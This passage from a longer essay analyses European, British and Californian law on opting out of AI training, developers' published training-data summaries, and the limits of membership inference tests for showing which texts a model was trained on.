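The German photographer Robert Kneschke brought the leading case. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to check it against its caption, and the agency's terms barred automated programs. On 27 September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim because LAION could use the research exception, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. The court still discussed whether the agency's terms would have been a valid reservation under Article 4. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* reports that the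 court thought plain language could be machine-readable and that a reservation did not have to mention text and data mining. This reasoning has some force against AI developers in particular, since the language models they sell can interpret written terms.

The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It agreed that LAION qualified for the research exception, as Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains, but took a stricter view of the agency's terms. A reservation in plain language was not enough, according to heise online's *AI Training*. The court judged the terms by the technology available in 2021, when LAION made its copy, and Kneschke had not shown that crawlers could reliably interpret them then. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

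Two months earlier, Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court had taken the opposite view in BoligPortal v ReData, accepting a scraping ban written on an ordinary web page that contained the site's data policy. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes this as effectively treating anything publicly accessible online as machine-readable. In 2024, an Amsterdam court had required that automated systems be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, which is closer to Hamburg's position. Neither the Danish nor the Dutch case concerned AI training.

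I think the Hamburg appeal court has the better reading, because the "machine-readable" requirement would add very little if every web page met it. But the result of its test depends on the technology available at the time. The same unedited sentence may fail as a reservation in 2021 and succeed in 2026, and neither side can be sure when it became effective. A publisher that wants certainty should put its refusal in robots.txt as well as in its terms.

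LAION's victory also offers commercial developers limited help, because the research exception protected only the copies LAION made. A company that downloads the images from LAION's links makes its own copies and has to justify them under Article 4. Sharing text collections raises a further problem, because they contain the works themselves and not just links. In *Key Issues* (2026), a response to a Commission consultation, Creative Commons asks the EU to clarify that researchers may share the datasets they mine, which suggests that they cannot now rely on Article 3 to do so.

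### A singer, some dolphins and the Court of Justice

The EU's highest court has yet to rule on any of this. The first case about generative AI to reach it came from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that sued Google in Budapest. In July 2023, one of its websites, which covers Lake Balaton, reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. Rijo (2026) writes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini's summary of the article mentioned a 25-metre pool and critics of the plan, neither of which appeared in the original.

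Like Company accused Google of training Gemini on its articles and reproducing them in answers. It relied on the separate right that the directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles. The Article 4 exception also applies to that separate right. The Court's Grand Chamber held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represents Google.

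On 3 November, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that no evidence showed that Google had used Like Company's articles to train Gemini, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. The first reason would trouble most publishers, because a right to refuse training is of little use in court if they can't show that any training took place.

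Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discussed training anyway and concluded that Article 4 generally covers it, though he warned that some of his views on training were provisional. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, sets out the conditions Szpunar attached. Developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or circumvent technical protection, and they must respect machine-readable refusals. Szpunar named robots.txt as a common way to refuse and also accepted Google-Extended. Terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them, a test that resembles Hamburg's. He pointed to the public summary of training content that the AI Act requires as a way to check whether developers comply.

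His advice on chatbot answers is more favourable to publishers, although anyone may still repeat the facts in an article. A chatbot that retrieves an article to answer a question may infringe the publisher's right if it bypassed a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original.

Google had argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone implicitly agrees to their use in chatbot answers. An American court accepted a similar argument in Field v. Google, but Szpunar rejected Google's because the same bots serve both its search engine and its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, finds this hard to reconcile with a later passage, where Szpunar says publishers are in a "strong bargaining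 position" because chatbots need their news. Schrepel's criticism is persuasive because a local newspaper that withholds its articles may lose most of its readers, while Google can answer from another newspaper.

A newspaper that writes no rule against training hasn't consented to it, but Article 4 still permits the copying.

The opinion doesn't bind the Court, which often follows such advice but has not yet ruled. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) had urged the Court to be cautious. If the judges also find the training questions inadmissible, they may leave the meaning of "machine-readable" to national courts for some time.

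### What the AI Act requires

Under the directive, a publisher can sue over a copy of its article. The AI Act adds a duty that a regulator can enforce even if no publisher sues. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) has required providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must include steps to identify and respect reservations under Article 4 of the directive, using "state-of-the-art technologies" where necessary. The duty also applies to developers who release their models as open source.

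The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies. They also promise to follow other machine-readable protocols if a European or international standards body has adopted them, or if rightholders widely use them and the parties have agreed on them in discussions at EU level.

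Signatories of the Code promise not to circumvent effective technical measures that restrict access, including paywalls and subscription systems. They also promise to keep their crawlers away from websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers, to tell rightholders about the crawlers they use, and to provide a contact for complaints. The Code encourages but does not require signatories that run search engines to ensure that refusing training doesn't harm a site's place in search results.

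These promises concern crawling for training, so OpenAI can exempt ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer a user's question, provided the company doesn't collect training data that way. The Code's robots.txt commitment applies to crawlers that signatories run or have others run for them. It doesn't apply when a developer downloads a ready-made corpus such as C4, because the download doesn't involve crawling the newspaper's site. The developer's wider duty under Article 53(1)(c) still covers the downloaded copy, but the Code gives much less detail about how to meet that duty.

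Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made none of the copyright promises. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) describes the signatories as most of the largest American and European model companies. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developers, so it left out ByteDance, whose crawler ignored robots.txt on Liu and colleagues' test sites. Developers who did not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

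### What the AI Office can do

The Commission has supervised these duties through its AI Office from the start, but could not impose penalties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to correct a breach and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, this is far more than California's penalties for ignoring Global Privacy Control. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's main proposal to amend the Act, from November 2025, chiefly sought to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems and did not change Article 53(1)(c).

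Under a recital in the Act, the AI Office should check whether a developer has met its obligations, but not assess the training data work by work. If the newspaper complains that OpenAI ignored its Disallow line, the Office can ask how OpenAI's crawlers handle robots.txt, but it is unlikely to rule on the flood article. Any fine would go to public funds, so to get compensation the newspaper would still have to bring a copyright claim in a national court and prove the copying there.

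### Choosing the protocols that count

The Code names only robots.txt. Many other signals are competing to be accepted next, and they differ in where the refusal is stored. A location-based signal applies to an address on a website, while an asset-based one is stored in the work's file and can stay with it when the file is copied. Hutiri and colleagues note that the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) can do both, because a rightholder can place it in a file at the root of a site, in HTTP headers, in a page's code or in a file's metadata. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* also lists TDM·AI, C2PA and IPTC PLUS, each with its own vocabulary.

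In late 2025, the Commission began consulting on which opt-out protocols developers should respect. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* records that the Commission extended the deadline by two weeks, to 23 January 2026. It planned to hold workshops for developers and rightholders afterwards, then publish a list of generally agreed protocols. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* reports that the Commission intends to review the list at least every two years. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a report by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, describes the aim as finding protocols that are technically feasible and broadly accepted.

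A protocol can easily meet one of those requirements and not the other. Picture agencies have good reason to want metadata that stays with an image, but a developer would have to read it in every file it downloads, and many websites strip metadata when someone uploads a picture. The technology industry would prefer the Commission to wait for international standards. Wham (2026) warned in *Copyright & AI*, published in September on an industry association's website, that requiring ineffective opt-outs would make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive. The warning comes from an interested party, but a long list of overlapping signals would create work and contradictions. Waiting years for a standard would also have disadvantages, mostly for rightholders.

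In October, Creative Commons said there was still "no agreed standard" and complained that developers did not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposed a European registry of opt-outs. According to Cooper, the Code's drafting had also helped prompt the IETF's work on a common vocabulary for AI preferences, known as AIPREF.

Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, also advise AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt or CAPTCHAs (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). The Board presents this as a way to collect less personal data. If it keeps the advice, a robots.txt rule could matter even for pages that copyright doesn't protect, such as lists of names.

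### From a norm to a legal duty

The EU has given robots.txt legal backing, as California did for Global Privacy Control. In Europe, a developer that ignores the file may infringe copyright and break the AI Act.

Supporters also consider the opt-out a fair compromise. In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) argues that it spares developers from licensing every item while letting rightholders keep control. Biga, whose research Meta funded, acknowledges that the arrangement gives up some economic gain to protect creators. He adds that it can work only with clear criteria for a valid reservation and standard, machine-readable ways to express one. Robots.txt is a good candidate, but Europe hasn't settled which other methods count.

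Many rightholders object to having to act at all. Hutiri and colleagues argue that copyright normally requires permission in advance, whereas an opt-out makes creators find and refuse each use. An illustrator with work on dozens of websites can't realistically keep every refusal up to date. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries to make protection depend on formalities such as registration, and Bersh contends in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne* that Article 4 in effect imposes one. The EU can answer that authors who don't opt out keep their copyright and lose control over only one kind of use. Szpunar also found that the treaty-based test for copyright exceptions did not require a narrower reading of Article 4. Even if Article 4 complies with the treaty, creators still have to opt out, which is hardest for those who don't know what robots.txt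 is.

Opt-outs are harder to apply to material on other people's sites. Article 4 lets a rightholder reserve the use of a work and does not limit the reservation to one web address. The freelance photographer could therefore argue that a refusal on her own website covers copies of her flood picture everywhere. But a crawler that finds the picture on a fan site cannot detect that refusal. Metadata inside the file would help if the fan site preserved it. A registry could help even without the metadata, if developers could match the copy to its entry. A website may also refuse training on behalf of its users without holding the rights it claims to reserve.

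The opt-out has little effect on models that already exist. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, developers of older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn material where this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. A court could go further if a model contains protected text. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover the copies inside them. That ruling helps songwriters whose lyrics a model can reproduce, but probably not the newspaper, whose article may not be stored in the model in recognisable form.

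Much of the training also takes place outside Europe. Copyright is territorial, so German or French law does not ordinarily govern a copy a company makes on servers in Virginia. The AI Act is meant to close this gap by making compliance a condition of selling in the EU. According to one of its recitals, a developer should respect reservations wherever it trained the model, so that companies can't gain an advantage from weaker rules elsewhere. But recitals guide interpretation and can't create duties on their own. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines, among other questions, whether the Act improperly reaches beyond Europe's borders.

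The narrower reading seems sounder to me for copyright claims, and the broader one for the regulator. A newspaper probably can't use German copyright law against copying in Virginia, but the EU can set conditions for models sold in its own market, as it does for foreign cars and toys. The difference matters because the newspaper can bring a copyright claim itself but has to rely on the AI Office to enforce the EU's conditions.

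In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution urging new rules to protect creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). The resolution did not change the law, but the Commission has since opened a consultation on copyright and AI. Creative Commons proposed a registry in its response.

### The United Kingdom hesitates

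The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for applying the directive and never adopted Article 4. British law has a mining exception only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains on the flood article in Britain generally needs a licence whether or not the newspaper has objected.

In December 2024 the UK government proposed moving towards the European model. Its preferred option would have let developers mine material they could lawfully access unless the rightholder had reserved it, and would have introduced new transparency duties. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against the plan. Of the people who responded through the consultation's online form, 88% wanted licences to be required in all cases, and only 3% backed the government's option. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures show how strongly creators felt rather than what the public thought.

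The House of Lords repeatedly tried to add transparency rules for AI developers to the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The government resisted, but the Act obliged it to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects. In the report, published in March 2026, the government dropped its preference for an opt-out without choosing a replacement. Existing copyright law therefore stayed in place, along with the need for a licence.

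That rule is stricter than the EU's on paper but reaches less training in practice. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the developer Stability AI in London over the use of its photographs, then abandoned its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. A developer can therefore train abroad and offer the model in Britain with less legal risk, and Britain has no equivalent of Article 53(1)(c) requiring developers to respect opt-outs in order to sell their models there. So far British publishers have gained their clearest new control from competition law, through the CMA's rules for Google.

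## 2024–2026: Laws that make developers describe their training data

A right to refuse training is hard to enforce when publishers can't find out whose pages a developer used, as Like Company's case against Google showed. To make enforcement easier, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. California has a similar but looser law. So far, the largest developers' summaries have described kinds of websites without naming any, so the owner of a site that refused training can't tell from them whether those developers used its pages.

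### The Commission's template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers must fill in. The form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and applies to open-source models too. Developers don't have to report pages that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

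| Type of data | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| All training data | Size of each medium in one of three bands, kinds of content, languages, latest collection date |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already public, otherwise a general description |
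| Pages crawled by or for the developer | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, months of collection, kinds of site, top domains |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on it, and which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books |

Developers must also describe how they respect rights reservations and remove illegal content. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used in its medium.

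The size bands are too wide to distinguish most models. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 models and found six in the top band for text, which starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit. The six included xAI's Grok 4.5 and a small open model from Hugging Face with three billion parameters.

The list of domains comes closest to answering the newspaper's question. A developer ranks the domains it crawled by the amount of content it took and names the top 10%. If it crawled 20 million domains, it would name two million, which would probably include a newspaper with thousands of articles online but not a photographer's thirty-page portfolio. Small and medium-sized firms need to name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so their lists would leave out most local newspapers.

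The list also omits pages taken from a public dataset. Common Crawl goes in the summary's row for public datasets, where the developer need only give its name and a link. If a developer took the flood article from Common Crawl, the summary need not mention the newspaper's domain. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped an unlisted domain for training, but answering is voluntary.

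Developers must publish the summary by the day a model enters the EU market. For models that entered before 2 August 2025, they have until 2 August 2027. They may leave gaps in the summaries for these older models if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but they must explain why. This exception is practical, but it gives the most help to developers that kept the worst records.

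### Summaries by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared the day before the model entered the European market. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated the day of the model's release. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and is dated July 2026, about eight months after the first of those models reached the market.

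| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Crawlers | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | A link to Google's list |
| Dates of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Only a "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025 |
| Crawled domains named | None | None | None |
| Stated response to refusals | GPTBot rules, also applied to public web datasets | robots.txt "where appropriate" | robots.txt and Google-Extended |

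OpenAI names categories, such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", rather than individual domains. Anthropic mentions technical documentation, reference sites and mathematics sites, and adds that the data includes top-level domains such as .com, .org and .net, which excludes very few websites. Google refers to educational, government, legal and research websites. None of the three lists news as a category, but this doesn't show that they left news out, because each company presents its categories as examples or as the most relevant ones.

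OpenAI doesn't explain its dates. The company was founded in December 2015 and announced GPTBot, the only crawler it names, in 2023, so someone else must have collected the oldest pages unless the dates refer to something other than the crawl.

The newspaper can learn slightly more from OpenAI's comments on public datasets. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply refusals of GPTBot to those datasets "where those signals are available". It may therefore have dropped the 2019 copy of the flood article after the newspaper blocked GPTBot in 2023. Such a check would solve much of the problem of pages crawled before a site refused. But OpenAI doesn't specify which date's robots.txt it consults or how many pages it has removed, and the check would miss a copy on another site. Anthropic describes only what ClaudeBot does, so the newspaper can't tell from its summary what happened to copies from Common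 Crawl.

A newspaper that disallowed Google-Extended can point to Google's promise, but it can't check whether Google kept it. The use of Common Crawl would be easier to check if OpenAI and Anthropic named the monthly crawls they used, because the newspaper could then look for its article in those crawls.

OpenAI and Anthropic also report training on users' conversations, subject to privacy settings or permission. This confirms one part of the route that Liu and colleagues described, in which an assistant fetches a page and its text ends up in a conversation. Neither company says whether it removes the fetched text before training. The template offers only "yes" and "no" for licensed data, but OpenAI added a third box marked "Other" and wrote about broad partnerships.

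### Low grades and late publication

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, that most developers mentioned Common Crawl without giving a version, and that many summaries were hard to find.

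By December the group had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but had none, a count it calls preliminary. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The best grades went to smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The comparison somewhat favors them because, according to Maynard, the Swiss initiative trained its Apertus model only on public datasets and ran no crawler, so it had no domains to list. OpenAI has more to disclose, but that doesn't explain why it names no domains.

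The threat of fines seems to have had more effect than the duty itself. In December 2025, four months after the rule took effect, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only brief descriptions of their data. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines.

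Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with European copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office contacted developers that had published no summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores repeated requests can be fined for that alone. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, which the newspaper could use to object to a missing domain list.

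Stanford researchers had found similar secrecy before most of these summaries appeared. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The two averages are only roughly comparable because the researchers revised the questions and added companies.

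A good answer in the index may still be of little use to a publisher. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* awards Google the point for crawling because the company names its crawlers and explains Google-Extended. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites Anthropic's statements that its crawler follows robots.txt and that site owners can easily identify its visits. These disclosures help a site refuse future crawling, but a developer can make them without naming any site it has already used.

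### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics. These include the data's sources, when the data was collected, whether collection continues, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports. The law doesn't expressly require a list of crawled websites, so a newspaper could learn that a developer used copyrighted web pages without learning whose pages they were.

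xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and described datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its claims rested on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, and on the Fifth and Fourteenth, which protect property and due process.

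On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker (2026) stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In July, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, expected the Ninth Circuit to rule later in the year (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). That month xAI published its first European summary, for Grok 4.5. Its willingness to complete the EU's form makes it harder to believe that every high-level summary destroys a trade secret, though it doesn't settle the constitutional question.

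### The case for secrecy

The choice and mixture of training data can give a developer an advantage. A competitor that knew which sources OpenAI had found useful, and in what proportions, could avoid much expensive experimentation. The Commission accepted this argument and did not ask for the exact mix. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complains that the Commission weakened its proposal for precise figures on size and composition.

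The argument is weaker for a list of domains, because knowing that a developer crawled a local newspaper reveals little about how it filtered or weighted the text. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also objects that xAI took personal data and copyrighted works from others and is claiming them as its own secret. In its brief supporting California, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

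Security is another possible reason for secrecy. Someone who wants to plant false or harmful text in a future model's training data could use a detailed list of sources to choose which sites to tamper with. But they can already guess that developers use Common Crawl and large reference sites, and a list published after training can't help them tamper with the data used for the finished model. Developers could also delay publication or leave out particularly vulnerable sites.

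Disclosure also exposes developers to lawsuits. This probably explains some of the vagueness, since a domain list would give a publisher such as Like Company the evidence it lacked. The legal risk is a poor argument against the European rule, because the Commission says one purpose of the summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

Confidential access could let someone check a developer's claims without exposing trade secrets. Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) that the AI Office already has powers of this kind. But the office doesn't check individual works, so the newspaper would still have no answer. One remedy would be to make the Commission's voluntary recommendation compulsory. A site owner would prove control of a domain and ask whether the developer had used it, and the AI Office could audit a sample of the replies.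 Competitors would learn little, because each owner could ask only about its own site.

### A full record for each document

Answering the newspaper's question requires a more detailed record than either law requires. The record for the flood article in a corpus built from C4 might contain the following.

| Field | Entry for the flood article | Could an opt-out signal fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Web address and digest of the copy | No |
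| Route | CCBot, Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, then C4 | No |
| Date | Day and time of the fetch | No |
| Terms when fetched | robots.txt allowed CCBot | Yes |
| Terms before training | GPTBot and CCBot disallowed since August 2023 | Yes, if the developer checks again |
| Rightsholders | The newspaper, and the photographer for the picture | Only if the signal names them |
| Processing | Filters passed, duplicates merged, other addresses found | No |
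| Use | Which models, at which stage of training | No |
| Content checks | Personal data, dangerous material, test questions | No |

An opt-out signal therefore supplies little beyond the terms. If a developer obeys a refusal, the page never enters the corpus, so the corpus contains no record of the page. To show an outsider that it left the page out deliberately, the developer must keep a separate log of exclusions with the reason for each.

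Storage would not be a serious obstacle. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, contains 10 billion documents. A 500-byte record for each document would take up about five terabytes in total, roughly as much as the compressed text files from one monthly Common Crawl. Reconstructing the history of data that a developer collected years ago without such records would be far harder, and some of that history would be impossible to recover.

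Even this record would not explain why a developer chose one source or discarded another. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that laws focused on what datasets contain do not reveal the practices, standards and reasons that shape them. This applies to C4, whose filter for standard notices deleted some statements of terms. A newspaper could see from the record that its article had passed the filter, but would need the filter's rules to learn what had happened to the notice below the article. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare data disclosures to nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

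### Personal data, dangerous content and test questions

A site's permission to train on its pages does little to settle whether they belong in a corpus. A newspaper article about a flood may name residents who lost their homes, and the newspaper can't waive their privacy rights by letting Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, collect the page. Anthropic's notice on model training lists freely available web pages collected by ClaudeBot as a source of personal data.

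Permission to crawl a page doesn't make its content safe. A website might publish instructions for making a nerve agent and allow every crawler to collect them. Developers use the Commission's template to describe how they remove illegal content, but technical text can be dangerous without being illegal. Some developers have described even their removal of illegal content poorly. For example, AIAL found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

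Researchers often publish test questions openly so that anyone can use them, but a model that has trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. It had first reported training only on the public training set, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains that it had mixed the public training and test questions and trained on part of the mixture. The reported scores came from a separate, semi-private set that it had not trained on, so the error did not inflate them. Still, no robots.txt rule would have caught the error, and Anthropic's first description of its own training data was wrong.

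## 2022–2026: Testing a model for the data it was trained on

Suppose the newspaper has blocked GPTBot and CCBot since 2023, its server log shows no forbidden visits, and OpenAI's published summary names no websites. The newspaper could still test the model using membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training corpus. Such tests are usually too weak to support an accusation about a single article, but they work better on large collections and on text that a publisher planted in advance. Even then, a positive result shows only that the developer had the text, not that it came from the newspaper's site after the refusal.

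### Loss and false accusations

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) posed the basic question of whether an outsider who can query a model can tell if a given record was in its training data. They studied classifiers, which sort records into categories, and found that commercial ones could leak this information.

The simplest test for a language model uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each token) given the words before it. The tester averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities and compares the result with a threshold, t.

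```
loss(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(word 1) + ... + log p(word n)]
Call x a member of the corpus if loss(x) < t
```

If a three-word text gets probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.53. A tester using a threshold of 1.6 would call it a member of the training data. Training on a text tends to lower its loss, but a flood report full of stock phrases has a low loss even if the model was not trained on it. Testers therefore often subtract the same text's loss under a second model, called a reference model.

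In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model for the documents it was trained on. The test caught 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once (the true positive rate) and wrongly flagged 1% of documents it had not been trained on (the false positive rate).

| Articles really in the corpus | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
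|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, nearly every accusation would be wrong if the developer used only a few of the articles. The publisher also doesn't know which row applies, because that is part of what it wants to find out.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests also frequently flag texts that merely resemble a training example. They imagine an investigator presenting such a test to a judge, and the accused company discrediting it by showing how often it fails on similar material. Here, the company could use a rival newspaper's report of the same flood.

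### Near-chance results and the problem of dates

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the corpus. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection with a held-back portion for comparison. Except on computer code, no test reached an AUC of 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Across the whole Pile, the loss test scored 0.513 on the largest model. The researchers suggested that the tests did poorly because training usually uses each text about once among billions of words, and because texts overlap. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in held-back Wikipedia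 articles also appeared in the training data.

Others who reported AUCs above 0.7 on language models had typically taken their training texts from before a model's cutoff date and their comparison texts from after it. Duan and colleagues did the same by replacing the held-back Wikipedia articles with ones created at least three years later than those in the Pile. On the largest model, the AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.680 for the loss test and from 0.579 to 0.796 for the reference test. Only the comparison articles had changed, so most of the apparent success came from differences between older and newer articles, such as new names and events. Banaei and colleagues recount that Das and others later beat the best published results on several collections of this kind with classifiers that did not use the model.

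Newer tests do somewhat better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 tests on OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's successor to OLMo, after matching the training and non-training texts for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. As a check on the matching, a classifier that saw only the texts' words scored an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The best tests averaged 0.68, but curated mathematics problems raised that figure. On data from the first stage of training, which includes ordinary web pages, the leading general-purpose test averaged 0.59. Deliberately mismatching the two sets of texts shifted AUCs by up to 0.42, enough to make a test that performs at chance appear highly accurate.

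These tests may be weak because they use little computation. A stronger kind compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of many reference models, some trained with the text and some without. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models on parts of C4, each with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Under normal training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. It reached 0.797 when a model went through its data ten times. For many individual texts, the classification was close to random and could change with the random order of training. A newspaper could not train even one reference model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra, so these results give a rough upper limit on how well the simpler tests available to it could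 work.

Banaei and colleagues came closest to running a controlled trial. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2's main training and compared the result with the Allen Institute's own run, which differed only in lacking the insertions. Among pairs of documents the model had never seen before, the inserted document became more predictable than its partner 85% of the time. But the effect varied so much between documents that the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones, or 8.8% with a correction for each document's noise. It detected 52% of short, formulaic posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites when the threshold was set for those posts alone.

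The model had only a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. But the experiment also made testing easier than it would be in practice, because no outsider has a second version of a commercial model that differs only in whether it was trained on the disputed documents. Most of these tests also need the probability the model assigns to each word, which a chatbot's ordinary answers don't include.

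### The missing comparison set

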